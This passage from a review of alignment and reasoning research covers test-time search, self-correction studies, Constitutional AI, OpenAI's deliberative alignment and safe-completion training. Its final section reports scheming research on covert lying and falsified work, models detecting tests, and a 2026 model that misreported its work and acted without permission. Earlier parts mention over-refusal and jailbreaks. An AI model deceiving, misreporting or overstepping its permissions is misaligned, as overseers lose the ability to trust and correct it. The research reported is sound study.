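If sampling can recover even part of the gain, some of the ability must already be in the base model. To test how much, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. Tests on code and visual problems showed the same pattern. On one benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

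Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 1% of attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, it solves about 92% of them at least once (pass@256). If training raises the success rate to 50% on nine problems and lowers it to zero on the tenth, single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) rises from 1% to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 90%. Yue and colleagues saw pass@1 rise from 26.1% to 42.5% during training while pass@256 kept falling. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. On two AIME problems, they also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions.

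With so many attempts, a model may reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues checked the solutions to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems by hand and found valid reasoning behind at least one correct answer for 24 of the base model's 25 problems. The AIME results were less reassuring, with valid reasoning on 5 of 6 problems for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one, but the check covered too few problems to settle much.

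Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, though quadrupling the attempts per training problem helped slightly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can do this when it presents problems in a planned order. Zhang and colleagues object to inferring a model's limits from pass@k, because a finite number of attempts does not reveal every solution a model can produce, and the trained model's coverage may understate the value of what it learned.

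Yue and colleagues also found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (fine-tuned on its reasoning traces) solved more problems than its base model at every $k$. This result is compatible with the theorem that imitation is inferior, because the theorem assumes that the expert stays close to the base model, whereas DeepSeek-R1 is much stronger than the 7B model distilled from it.

To find out what training changes, Zhang and colleagues altered the base model's text during generation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested both versions on 120 AIME problems. In the main experiment, both models read the same text at each step. When their most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. Otherwise, the base model sampled as usual. The replacements made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a confidence interval of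 77% to 109%.

| What produces the answer | Accuracy on one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, using the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7 |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at fixed trigger points | 4.5 |
| Base model with the trained model's tokens where they disagree | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

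The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and this one word recovers about a third of the gain. Forcing "Wait" by rule did serious harm, even though the trained model writes it about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. In one successful response, the trained model's "Wait" came just after a sum and was followed by a check for double counting. But in a sample of successful responses, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were openings or pause words.

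This is useful evidence on whether reasoning models perform the operations of the older methods. The base model can write a check, since it writes 96% of the text here, and training seems to improve the choice of when to start one, though Zhang and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. Either way, evaluating and correcting a draft happens inside the chain of thought and affects the answer.

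Training removed much of the variety that best-of-N depends on. Among 16 responses to the same problem, the trained model used 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The hybrid kept more variety than the trained model and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. In mathematics, reinforcement learning therefore appears to have absorbed evaluation better than search.

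### Equal tokens

Pass@k compares models at equal numbers of attempts, not equal compute. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248, so two base attempts use about as many tokens as one trained attempt. With a perfect checker, the base model needs four attempts (20.8%), or twice the tokens, to match one from the trained model (19.8% in that run). The trained model's advantage shrinks as the token budget grows. At about 416,000 tokens per problem, the two are level, with 52.5% for 128 base attempts and 51.9% for 64 trained ones. At twice that budget, the base model leads 61.6% to 57.1%. The crossover comes earlier than at equal numbers of attempts, but few applications would use that many tokens on one question or have a perfect checker.

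A majority vote needs no checker. Averaged over the four competition years, a vote among 16 answers from the base model was right on 16.7% of the problems, while a single answer from the trained model was right on 19.3% and used about an eighth of the tokens. These figures exclude the compute used for training.

Li, Cao and colleagues report that their search method, CRISP, outperformed reasoning models on commonsense, social and logical questions by an average of 10% with a 1.5B base model and 5% with a 7B model. On mathematics, however, CRISP scored lower than models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 59% against 79% at the smaller size and 79% against 88% at the larger.

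The comparison also did not use equal compute. The results list about 1,000 tokens per answer for CRISP and up to 13,400 for the distilled models, but a separate analysis of token use puts CRISP at about 11,500 tokens per MATH problem, so the lower figure probably leaves out most of the candidates. The reward models in the main experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, several times the size of the smaller generator. Some of the gain on commonsense questions may come from knowledge in the reward model, which would fit with the gain being larger for the smaller generator. The distilled models learned by imitation, so the result provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

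Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tested whether one long chain of reasoning is the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They cut the chains of a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into episodes, separated by words such as "Wait". They stopped the chain after a given number of episodes, forced an immediate answer and took a majority vote over several such answers. On the harder questions, stopping earlier and voting often did better than letting the chain run on with the same computation. Later episodes often brought the model no closer to the answer.

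Qu and colleagues trace this to a reward that depends only on the final answer, so a chain that wanders before succeeding gets the same reward as one that makes steady progress. Their training method adds a bonus for each episode, equal to the change in the probability of eventually answering correctly. Compared with GRPO, it improved accuracy two to three times as much and used tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently. The bonus is close to the quantity that a process reward model estimates during search. *AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the link explicit by training one process reward model and using it both as a reward in reinforcement learning and as the scorer in a later search. The trained 7B model averaged 57.5% over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, compared with 48.9% for the original model.

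For mathematics at ordinary budgets, a model trained with reinforcement learning makes better use of the same tokens than repeated sampling from the model without that training, at least for the small open models tested. The trained model can do better still by voting across shorter chains instead of producing one long chain, and voting is a method applied outside the chain. These experiments do not compare a frontier model with and without reasoning training at equal compute. Developers' experience also differs from the results in the more optimistic search papers, as DeepSeek tried tree search and gave it up.

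### Answers without a key

Several of the methods above have no direct counterpart in alignment. Voting works because correct solutions end in the same number, and CRISP groups solutions for the same reason, but two good letters of condolence have no common final answer to count. Snell and colleagues trained their process reward model on completions that a program could mark, whereas a preference model learns only from human judgements.

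Karan and Du ran one test on open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2. Power sampling scored 2.9, 8.6 and 17.7 on their three models, against 2.4, 7.6 and 16.7 for GRPO. The differences are about a point or less, and GRPO had trained only on mathematics, so the test is not evidence about preference training. On the Phi model, plain low-temperature sampling scored 18.2, higher than both. CRISP did well on some non-mathematical tasks, but these are multiple-choice questions with an answer key.

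The scorers' failures probably carry over to alignment better than the gains do. Search exploited reward models trained on nearly perfect labels, on problems where every mistake could be counted afterwards. A model of human preference is trained on noisier labels, and when search exploits it, there may be no correct answers to check the results against.

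## Self-critique experiments: from prompted revision to self-correction learned in training

Self-critique needs no separate scorer, so it avoids the reward model's errors, but the generating model has to detect its own mistakes. Reasoning models draft, comment and redraft in a single stream of text. Of the older methods, self-critique looks most like this, so it is the one that reasoning models most likely absorbed, if they absorbed any.

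### The SELF-REFINE loop

If $x$ is the request and $y_t$ the current draft, each round of the SELF-REFINE loop of Madaan and colleagues makes two calls to the same model $M$, one for feedback and one for revision:

$$f_t = M(p_{\mathrm{fb}}, x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\mathrm{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$$

The second call includes all the earlier drafts and comments, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The feedback prompt contains examples of comments that point to a specific fault and propose a remedy. In one case, the draft program added the numbers from 1 to $N$ in a loop. The feedback was that the loop was slow and could be replaced with the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which the revision used. Specific comments matter a great deal on some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote a text with the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and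 0 with none.

Madaan and colleagues attribute the loop's tiny gain in mathematics to the feedback. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT commented that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain was more than 5 points.

### Critique as a source of training data

A few months earlier, Anthropic had used critique and revision for another purpose, to produce training data. In the first stage of *Constitutional AI* (2022), an assistant trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests. The same model then criticises each answer against a principle from a written list, the "constitution", and rewrites the answer. Anthropic then fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles. Those comparisons, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, are used to train a preference model that supplies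 the reward for reinforcement learning.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wireless network. The model drafts instructions, writes a critique saying that they help someone invade another person's privacy, and then writes a revision that declines and suggests asking for a guest password. Training teaches the model to reply to the request with the revision, so the finished model gives that kind of answer in one pass, without a critique. In this case, training took over the goal of self-critique about two years before o1, and the model no longer had to critique and revise its answers at inference time.

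### When a second look lowers accuracy

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could correct their reasoning without outside information. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. On the GSM8K school math problems, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama 2, an open model, from 62.0% to 36.5%. Other wordings of the review prompt changed the size of the drop, but none produced a gain. GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions each, so GPT-4's drop is a net loss of 13 correct answers.

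Three of GPT-3.5's transcripts show the possible outcomes:

- **Wrong to right.** Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16, and bags cost \$2. The first answer took off the missing quarter twice and came to \$18. The review noticed this and gave \$24.
- **Right to wrong.** Terry eats two yogurts a day, at four for \$5. The first answer was \$75 for 30 days. The review observed, correctly, that a pack lasts two days, but then multiplied the daily cost of \$2.50 by 15 instead of 30 and gave \$37.50.
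- **No change.** Three towns have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The first answer was 260. The review opened with an apology for a mistake, repeated the same sums and arrived at 260 again.

Whether a review helps on balance depends on how often each of the first two happens. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is

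$$a + (1-a)\,r - a\,b$$

which is higher than $a$ only if $r/b > a/(1-a)$. For a model that is right half the time, repairs have to be only slightly more likely than damage. For GPT-4 at 95.5%, the review has to be 21 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

Some earlier papers had reported large gains because they used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, which makes $b$ zero. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options. Guessing at random among the options not yet ruled out would do nearly as well, repairing half of the errors in two rounds and reaching about 88%. Without the key, GPT-3.5 dropped to 41.8%.

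Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. This fits the result of Madaan and colleagues, although the feedback there was too lenient, approving nearly every answer and so leaving accuracy unchanged. Here it was too harsh, because the prompt asked for problems and the models reported them even in correct answers. Voting gave higher accuracy for the same number of calls. A majority vote among three answers raised an earlier version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5% on GSM8K, while using three calls to answer, review and revise lowered the later version's accuracy by 0.8 points. Debate, in which several copies of the model criticise one another, reached 83.0% with nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine.

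### Rewarding the correction

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach a model when to change its answer. They first collected two-attempt transcripts from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH problems and fine-tuned the model on those in which the second attempt fixed the first. Its second attempts were still 14.2 points less accurate than its first. Adding transcripts in which both attempts were right prevented most of this drop in accuracy, but the model then made few corrections. A related method, which paired wrong answers with right ones, taught the model to repair the original model's mistakes better than its own.

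Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded the second attempt failed for a different reason. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not widen. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by correcting a bad first answer or by giving a good first answer and repeating it, and the model learned to do the latter.

Their method, SCoRe, makes repetition less attractive in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. Since the first answer can hardly improve, the model has to earn its reward by correcting. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

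$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 2$, two right answers earn 2 in total, a repaired answer earns 3, a spoiled one earns −1 and two wrong ones earn 0. On these totals, a model could profit from getting the first answer wrong on purpose. It evidently did not do so on any large scale, because first-attempt accuracy rose.

In one problem, a number $n$ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder of $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$. On its first attempt, the trained model correctly reduced this to $4 \cdot 6 \cdot 8 = 192$ but gave the remainder as 1. The prompt for the second attempt mentioned only that there might be an error. This time the model replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, and got $4 \cdot 6 \cdot 1 = 24$, which leaves the correct remainder, 3.

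The table gives percentages of 500 MATH problems.

| | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| With SELF-REFINE prompts | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuned on paired answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues report that training improved the effect of self-correction on accuracy by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Spoiling fewer right answers accounts for 14.4 points of the improvement, and repairing more wrong ones for only 1.2. The trained model had fewer wrong answers to repair, and it fixed 14.5% of them, against about 10% before. So training mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone, which addressed the problem that Huang and colleagues had identified.

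The gain is also smaller when compared with simpler training. Reinforcement learning for a single attempt reached 61.8%, and SCoRe reached 64.4% with two attempts, a difference of 2.6 points, or 13 problems. Self-correction worked well with voting when the budget was raised to 32 solutions per problem. A plain majority vote added 7.4 points, while sampling 16 solutions and correcting each one before the vote added 10.5.

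### Reflection without a second prompt

In SCoRe, a script still prompts the model for a second attempt. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such a script or a bonus for corrections. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the count of ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

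These counts are weak evidence of correction. The list includes "but" and "however", and longer responses tend to contain more of every word. DeepSeek also doubled the limit on response length at step 8,200, which sharply lengthened responses at about the time "wait" spiked. The transcript with the nested square roots, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment", is also weak evidence. The visible part of the re-evaluation repeats the earlier two squarings, and the published transcript breaks off before an answer.

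Some of this behaviour was present before any reinforcement learning. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B directly from its base version and tracked words for verifying, reflecting and correcting. The ratio of such words in its answers to AIME problems was already about 0.1 at step 0. It rose during training, as accuracy increased from 2.08% to 37.08%. Their recommended prompt suggests phrases such as "wait" and "double check", which may account for some of the words. Still, the result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the base model can already write a check.

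A model's check can also repeat its earlier reasoning without testing what that reasoning left out. Chen and colleagues print a trace on the smallest positive $a$ for which all the roots of $x^3 + ax^2 + ax + 1$ are real. The trained model finds $a = 3$ by assuming three negative roots and sets aside the case of one negative and two positive roots as more complex. It then writes that it will double-check whether a smaller value is possible, but it reuses the same inequality to confirm 3. The answer is right because the skipped case requires a negative $a$, which the check did not establish.

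### How often a reflection changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted such confirmations. They took 3,427 responses to five sets of mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, which ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection and sorted later candidates by whether they kept or changed the previous answer.

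Over 90% of the reflections kept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates the benefit of reflection, because most first answers were already right. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. This shortened responses by 30% but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The extra tokens therefore cut the error rate from 19.1% to 15.3%, removing a fifth of the errors. SCoRe's second attempt removed about a ninth. The models and problems differ, so the comparison is rough, but unprompted reflection does not look worse than deliberately trained self-correction.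 It may still be a poor use of tokens, since Qu and colleagues often gained more by stopping early and voting.

Reinforcement learning seems to have done little to improve this kind of repair. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after it. The accuracy of the first candidate answer rose by 7.7 points in the 7B model and 4.6 in the 32B model, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3. They also fine-tuned small models on reasoning traces, but the chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed at around 5% whether none, some or all of the traces contained a genuine repair.

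However, the count leaves out any repair made before the first complete answer. One AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. One factor gives 67 pairs and the other 51, which makes 118, but both include $(0,0)$, so the answer is 117. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, the base model misses the overlap and the trained model checks for it. By Kang and colleagues' definition, a model that writes 118 and then subtracts one has made a correction, but a model that accounts for the overlap before adding has only got its first answer right. Better first answers may therefore come partly from critique that happens before the model gives an answer.

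d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the trace. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and had GPT-4o label over a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. Only 6.31% of the traces contained a change of strategy. For the 1.5B model that supplied most of the data, traces with a change were right 2.57% of the time and the others 16.44%.

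That comparison exaggerates the harm. About five sixths of the changes occurred on Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved anyway. On mathematics alone the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and comparing traces on the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 points. Some of the remaining gap may arise because a model changes course when an attempt is already going badly. The models were also weak reasoners, since training had raised the 1.5B model's mathematics score by only 4 points. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro give two incompatible figures for how often DeepSeek-R1 itself changes course, at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another, so neither is very reliable.

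They also repeated the old experiment, asking the model to reconsider and sampling a second answer. On mathematics this raised the 1.5B model from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers going from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The formula above reconciles this gain with Huang and colleagues' apparently contradictory findings. The second pass corrected 23.3% of the wrong answers and made 22.8% of the right ones wrong. Because these rates were nearly equal, accuracy rose only because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 95.5% would fall to about 75%.

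### Facts and norms

All these counts depend on an answer key. The remainder in Kumar and colleagues' example is 3, whatever the critique concludes. When the critique in SELF-REFINE faults a reply about table tennis for ignoring the user's interest, or the critique in *Constitutional AI* faults an answer for helping an intruder, it applies a norm, and people can disagree about whether the revision is better. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may be good at applying norms even though they are bad at checking whether an answer is correct. A plausible explanation is that the norm can be written in the prompt and the breach is often visible in the text, whereas finding a slip in a calculation may require redoing it.

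But a norm that can be stated in the critique prompt can usually be stated in the first prompt too. When Madaan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, their loop raised its coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt had not clearly asked for all the words. When they added that instruction, a single answer covered 81.8%, and adding the loop lowered coverage to 75.1%. Some of the benefit of critique against a norm may therefore come from stating the norm more clearly than the first prompt did, and a model that has learned the norm in training would have less to gain from the loop.

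The evidence on reasoning models is almost entirely about facts. The reflection studies cover mathematics, crosswords and puzzles, and SCoRe covers mathematics and code. For norms, the main evidence is the preference results of Madaan and colleagues, which come from models that had no reasoning training. People judged a subset of the outputs, and GPT-4 often judged the rest, agreeing with people 68% to 82% of the time. Test-Time Preference Optimization also uses critique against a norm, but a reward model picks the answers, so its gains don't come from self-critique alone.

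DeepSeek's training gives some reason to expect a difference between the two. DeepSeek based its helpfulness reward on the final summary alone, and its harmlessness reward on the whole response, including the reasoning. Unlike SCoRe's bonus, neither rewarded improvement from one draft to the next. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules. OpenAI contrasted this with SELF-REFINE, arguing that such loops confine the model to a reasoning path fixed in advance. To count how often that kind of reasoning improves a draft, a judge other than the model would have to score the drafts as well as the final answer.

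## Deliberative alignment: training a model to reason about its safety rules

A self-critique loop needs its rules in the prompt, whereas OpenAI trained them into the weights of its o-series reasoning models, which recall the relevant rule in their chain of thought and apply it before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) illustrates this with a request written in a simple letter-substitution code, with instructions not to reveal the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, infers that the user wants to avoid the police, identifies the encoding as a likely trick, and checks the request against OpenAI's policy on illegal behaviour. It then refuses in one sentence.

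After earlier safety training, models still complied with some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. OpenAI attributes this to two features of that training. The models had to answer at once, however difficult the case, and they had to infer the safety rules from many labelled examples instead of reading them.

### From rules in the prompt to rules in the weights

The training has five steps:

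1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It takes a prompt $x$ from a known safety category, such as privacy or illegal activity, and adds the written rules $s$ for that category to the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message). The model generates a chain of thought $c$ that refers to the rules, and an answer $y$.
3. A reward model that can also read the rules scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
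4. OpenAI removes the rules from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them.
5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers safety prompts and the same reward model, which still has the rules, supplies the reward.

Removing the rules in step 4 is what makes the model learn them. The model samples with the rules in view, but training raises the probability of the same text without them:

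$$(c,y)\sim G_{\mathrm{base}}(\,\cdot\mid x,s), \qquad \max_{\theta} \sum_{\text{kept}} \log G_\theta(c,y\mid x)$$

To predict a chain of thought that quotes a rule no longer in the prompt, the model has to store the rule in its weights. The paper's introduction, as reprinted in the Chinese-language commentary *LLMs之o3*, calls this context distillation and cites earlier work for the technique.

In the earlier example, the model is asked how to get into a neighbour's wireless network, with the rules included in the prompt. One sample might quote the ban on helping people break the law and end by suggesting a guest password. Another might overlook the ban and give instructions. The reward model should reject the second sample. The first becomes a training example containing the request without the rules, followed by the chain of thought and the answer.

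Steps 2 and 3 generate candidates and keep the ones that a reward model prefers, as best-of-N does. The later steps train the model on the result, much as BOND does. Deliberative alignment therefore still uses a reward model and a selection step, but it uses them before release. When a user sends a query, the model writes one chain of thought and one answer, without an outside scorer.

This arrangement also puts the reward model's mistakes into the weights. A developer who runs best-of-N can replace a faulty scorer overnight, but one who has trained against it must retrain the model. Retraining is also necessary when the rules change, and OpenAI expected its policies to keep changing. The pipeline makes this less laborious because it generates training data from the written rules, without human-written answers. A new rule therefore requires new samples and more training but no new labelling,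 which weakens the old argument for aligning models without changing their weights.

### The dispute with Constitutional AI

OpenAI presented deliberative alignment as the first method to teach a model the text of its safety rules directly and train it to reason about them when it answers. The table compares it with three earlier methods.

| | Role of written rules in training | What the model does with a query |
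|---|---|---|
| RLHF | They guide the labelling of answers | Answers directly |
| Constitutional AI | They guide critiques, revisions and comparisons | Answers directly |
| SELF-REFINE | None, as there is no training | Follows a fixed sequence of prompts for feedback and revision |
| Deliberative alignment | They guide samples and scores, and chains that cite them become training text | Recalls the rules in its chain of thought, then answers |

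OpenAI says that Constitutional AI uses its principles only to generate training labels, so the model never learns the principles themselves. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, because in the first stage of Constitutional AI the principles also shape the revised answers on which the model trains. Both methods show a model written rules, have it use them to produce better answers, and then train on those answers with the rules removed. Both also finish with reinforcement learning on a model's judgements. BlueDot Impact's explainer *Deliberative alignment* describes OpenAI's last stage as similar to RLHF with another AI in place of human labellers, which also describes the last stage of Constitutional AI. Mowshowitz's *On Deliberative Alignment* also points out similarities as well as differences between the two methods.

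Constitutional AI discards the critique before training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment instead trains the model on the reasoning about the rule along with the answer, so the finished model reasons about the rule again for each new query. This uses more tokens, but it may help with unfamiliar cases. For example, a model that has learned only which requests to refuse might miss an encoded one, but a model that decodes the request first can apply the ordinary rule.

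Mowshowitz mainly objects to the training loop, in which the model helps to write its own training data and a model judges the outputs, with no human feedback until the final evaluation. Training could therefore amplify a mistake in the starting model or the rules. He considers the method excellent for a model that is already well aligned and makes errors within a fixed set of rules, but would be frightened to see it used as the main alignment strategy. He worries partly about much more capable models that might deceive their trainers, a concern the o1 results cannot settle. His more ordinary worry is reward over-optimisation, since a judge that is given the rules can still misapply them.

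### What o1 gained

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One test was StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests combined with jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). Another was the harmless part of XSTest, which includes questions such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. The o1 models improved on the best available combinations of the two scores. This is a stronger result than a gain on either test alone, because a model can always resist more jailbreaks by refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

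OpenAI reported in its launch announcement for o1 that earlier models scored 22 out of 100 on one of its hardest jailbreak tests, while o1 scored 84. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces the passage as study material. If the score is the percentage of safe answers, unsafe answers fell from 78% to 16%, or by about four fifths.

These results support the claim that learned reasoning took over the safety goal of inference-time alignment, but they don't show that the reasoning caused the improvement. The o1 models differed from GPT-4o in both general and safety training, and they used far more computation per answer. GPT-4o with a reward model and the same number of tokens as o1 would have been a closer comparison. Mowshowitz also points out that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models without this kind of reasoning, so attacks aimed at the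 chain of thought might succeed more often.

Another difficulty is that OpenAI relied on its own policies in both training and grading. The *o1 system card* (2024) describes an automated grader that checks whether an output is unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and whether the model complied with a harmless request. The judge used in training also had access to OpenAI's policies. A high score therefore shows that o1 follows OpenAI's rules as an automated grader applies them. That was the method's goal, but people outside the company might judge safety differently.

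The paper tested the stages separately. According to its introduction, as reprinted in *LLMs之o3*, the ablations (experiments that leave out one part of the training) showed that supervising the reasoning provides a strong prior, which reinforcement learning then refines. In other words, fine-tuning on the filtered chains already gives the model much of the behaviour. Mowshowitz reads the results as showing that o1 does somewhat better with more reasoning, but on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation. OpenAI pursued this question a month later in *Trading inference time compute for adversarial robustness* (2025), which compared the defending model's computation with the attacker's resources.

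An early outside study, *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), found that o1 did not reason about safety on every request. In one case, o1 showed no reasoning before refusing a harmless request with a clearly stated purpose. The study suggests that with more reasoning, o1 could have given a safe and helpful answer.

### A different reward for GPT-5

OpenAI's next change kept the reasoning but altered what training rewarded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness in o3, which OpenAI had trained with deliberative alignment to either comply or refuse. They gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, one worded like an engineering exercise and the other slightly more suspicious. It answered the first in full and refused the second. In the published parts of the two chains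 of thought, o3 plans the calculation for the first prompt and cites the policy only for the second. So the learned rules helped only when the wording of the request led the model to recall them.

For GPT-5, OpenAI still fine-tuned on chains that cite the rules and still filtered them with a judge. But the examples now included a third option besides answering and refusing, which was to give general guidance without the dangerous details. In reinforcement learning, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety ($s$) and one for helpfulness ($h$), and the reward is their product:

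$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question is fully helpful but scores 0.1 for safety, and a bare refusal is fully safe but scores 0.1 for helpfulness. Each gets a reward of 0.1. A safe answer that explains the general principles and points to a licensed professional might score 0.6 for helpfulness and get a reward of 0.6. The previous reward depended on whether the model had refused correctly, so it was unclear how to score such an answer.

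Both reward models receive only the prompt and the final answer, whereas DeepSeek applied its harmlessness reward to the reasoning as well. Scoring the reasoning gives the trainer more control over it but could also teach a model to write reasoning that looks compliant.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The new version gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear. On other requests it was about as safe as the old one, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice at least one point more.

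The human evaluation is more convincing. Three to five reviewers judged each of 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| | Answers rated safe | Share of prompts where its answer was the more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: new training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The last two rows compare products that differ in many ways, but the first two isolate the effect of the safety training. Both models in that pair could reason before answering, so the gain came from the new policy-aware training target, not from reasoning alone. The quality of the alignment in this method therefore still depends heavily on reward models, even though none runs when the model answers users.

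GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### Honesty and permission

As models began to carry out tasks with tools, OpenAI's alignment goals came to cover what a model does and whether it reports this truthfully, as well as which requests it refuses. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* extended the method to covert actions, such as lying, falsifying work or hiding a broken rule. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini on a written specification against such behaviour, again with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and tested them in 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear. Some of the improvement probably came from the models recognising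 that they were being tested, and later training for capability reversed part of the benefit.

The problem persisted in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the model fell short on safety. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than the model before it about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Zeff's source was Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems and a co-author of both the deliberative alignment paper and the one on safe completions.

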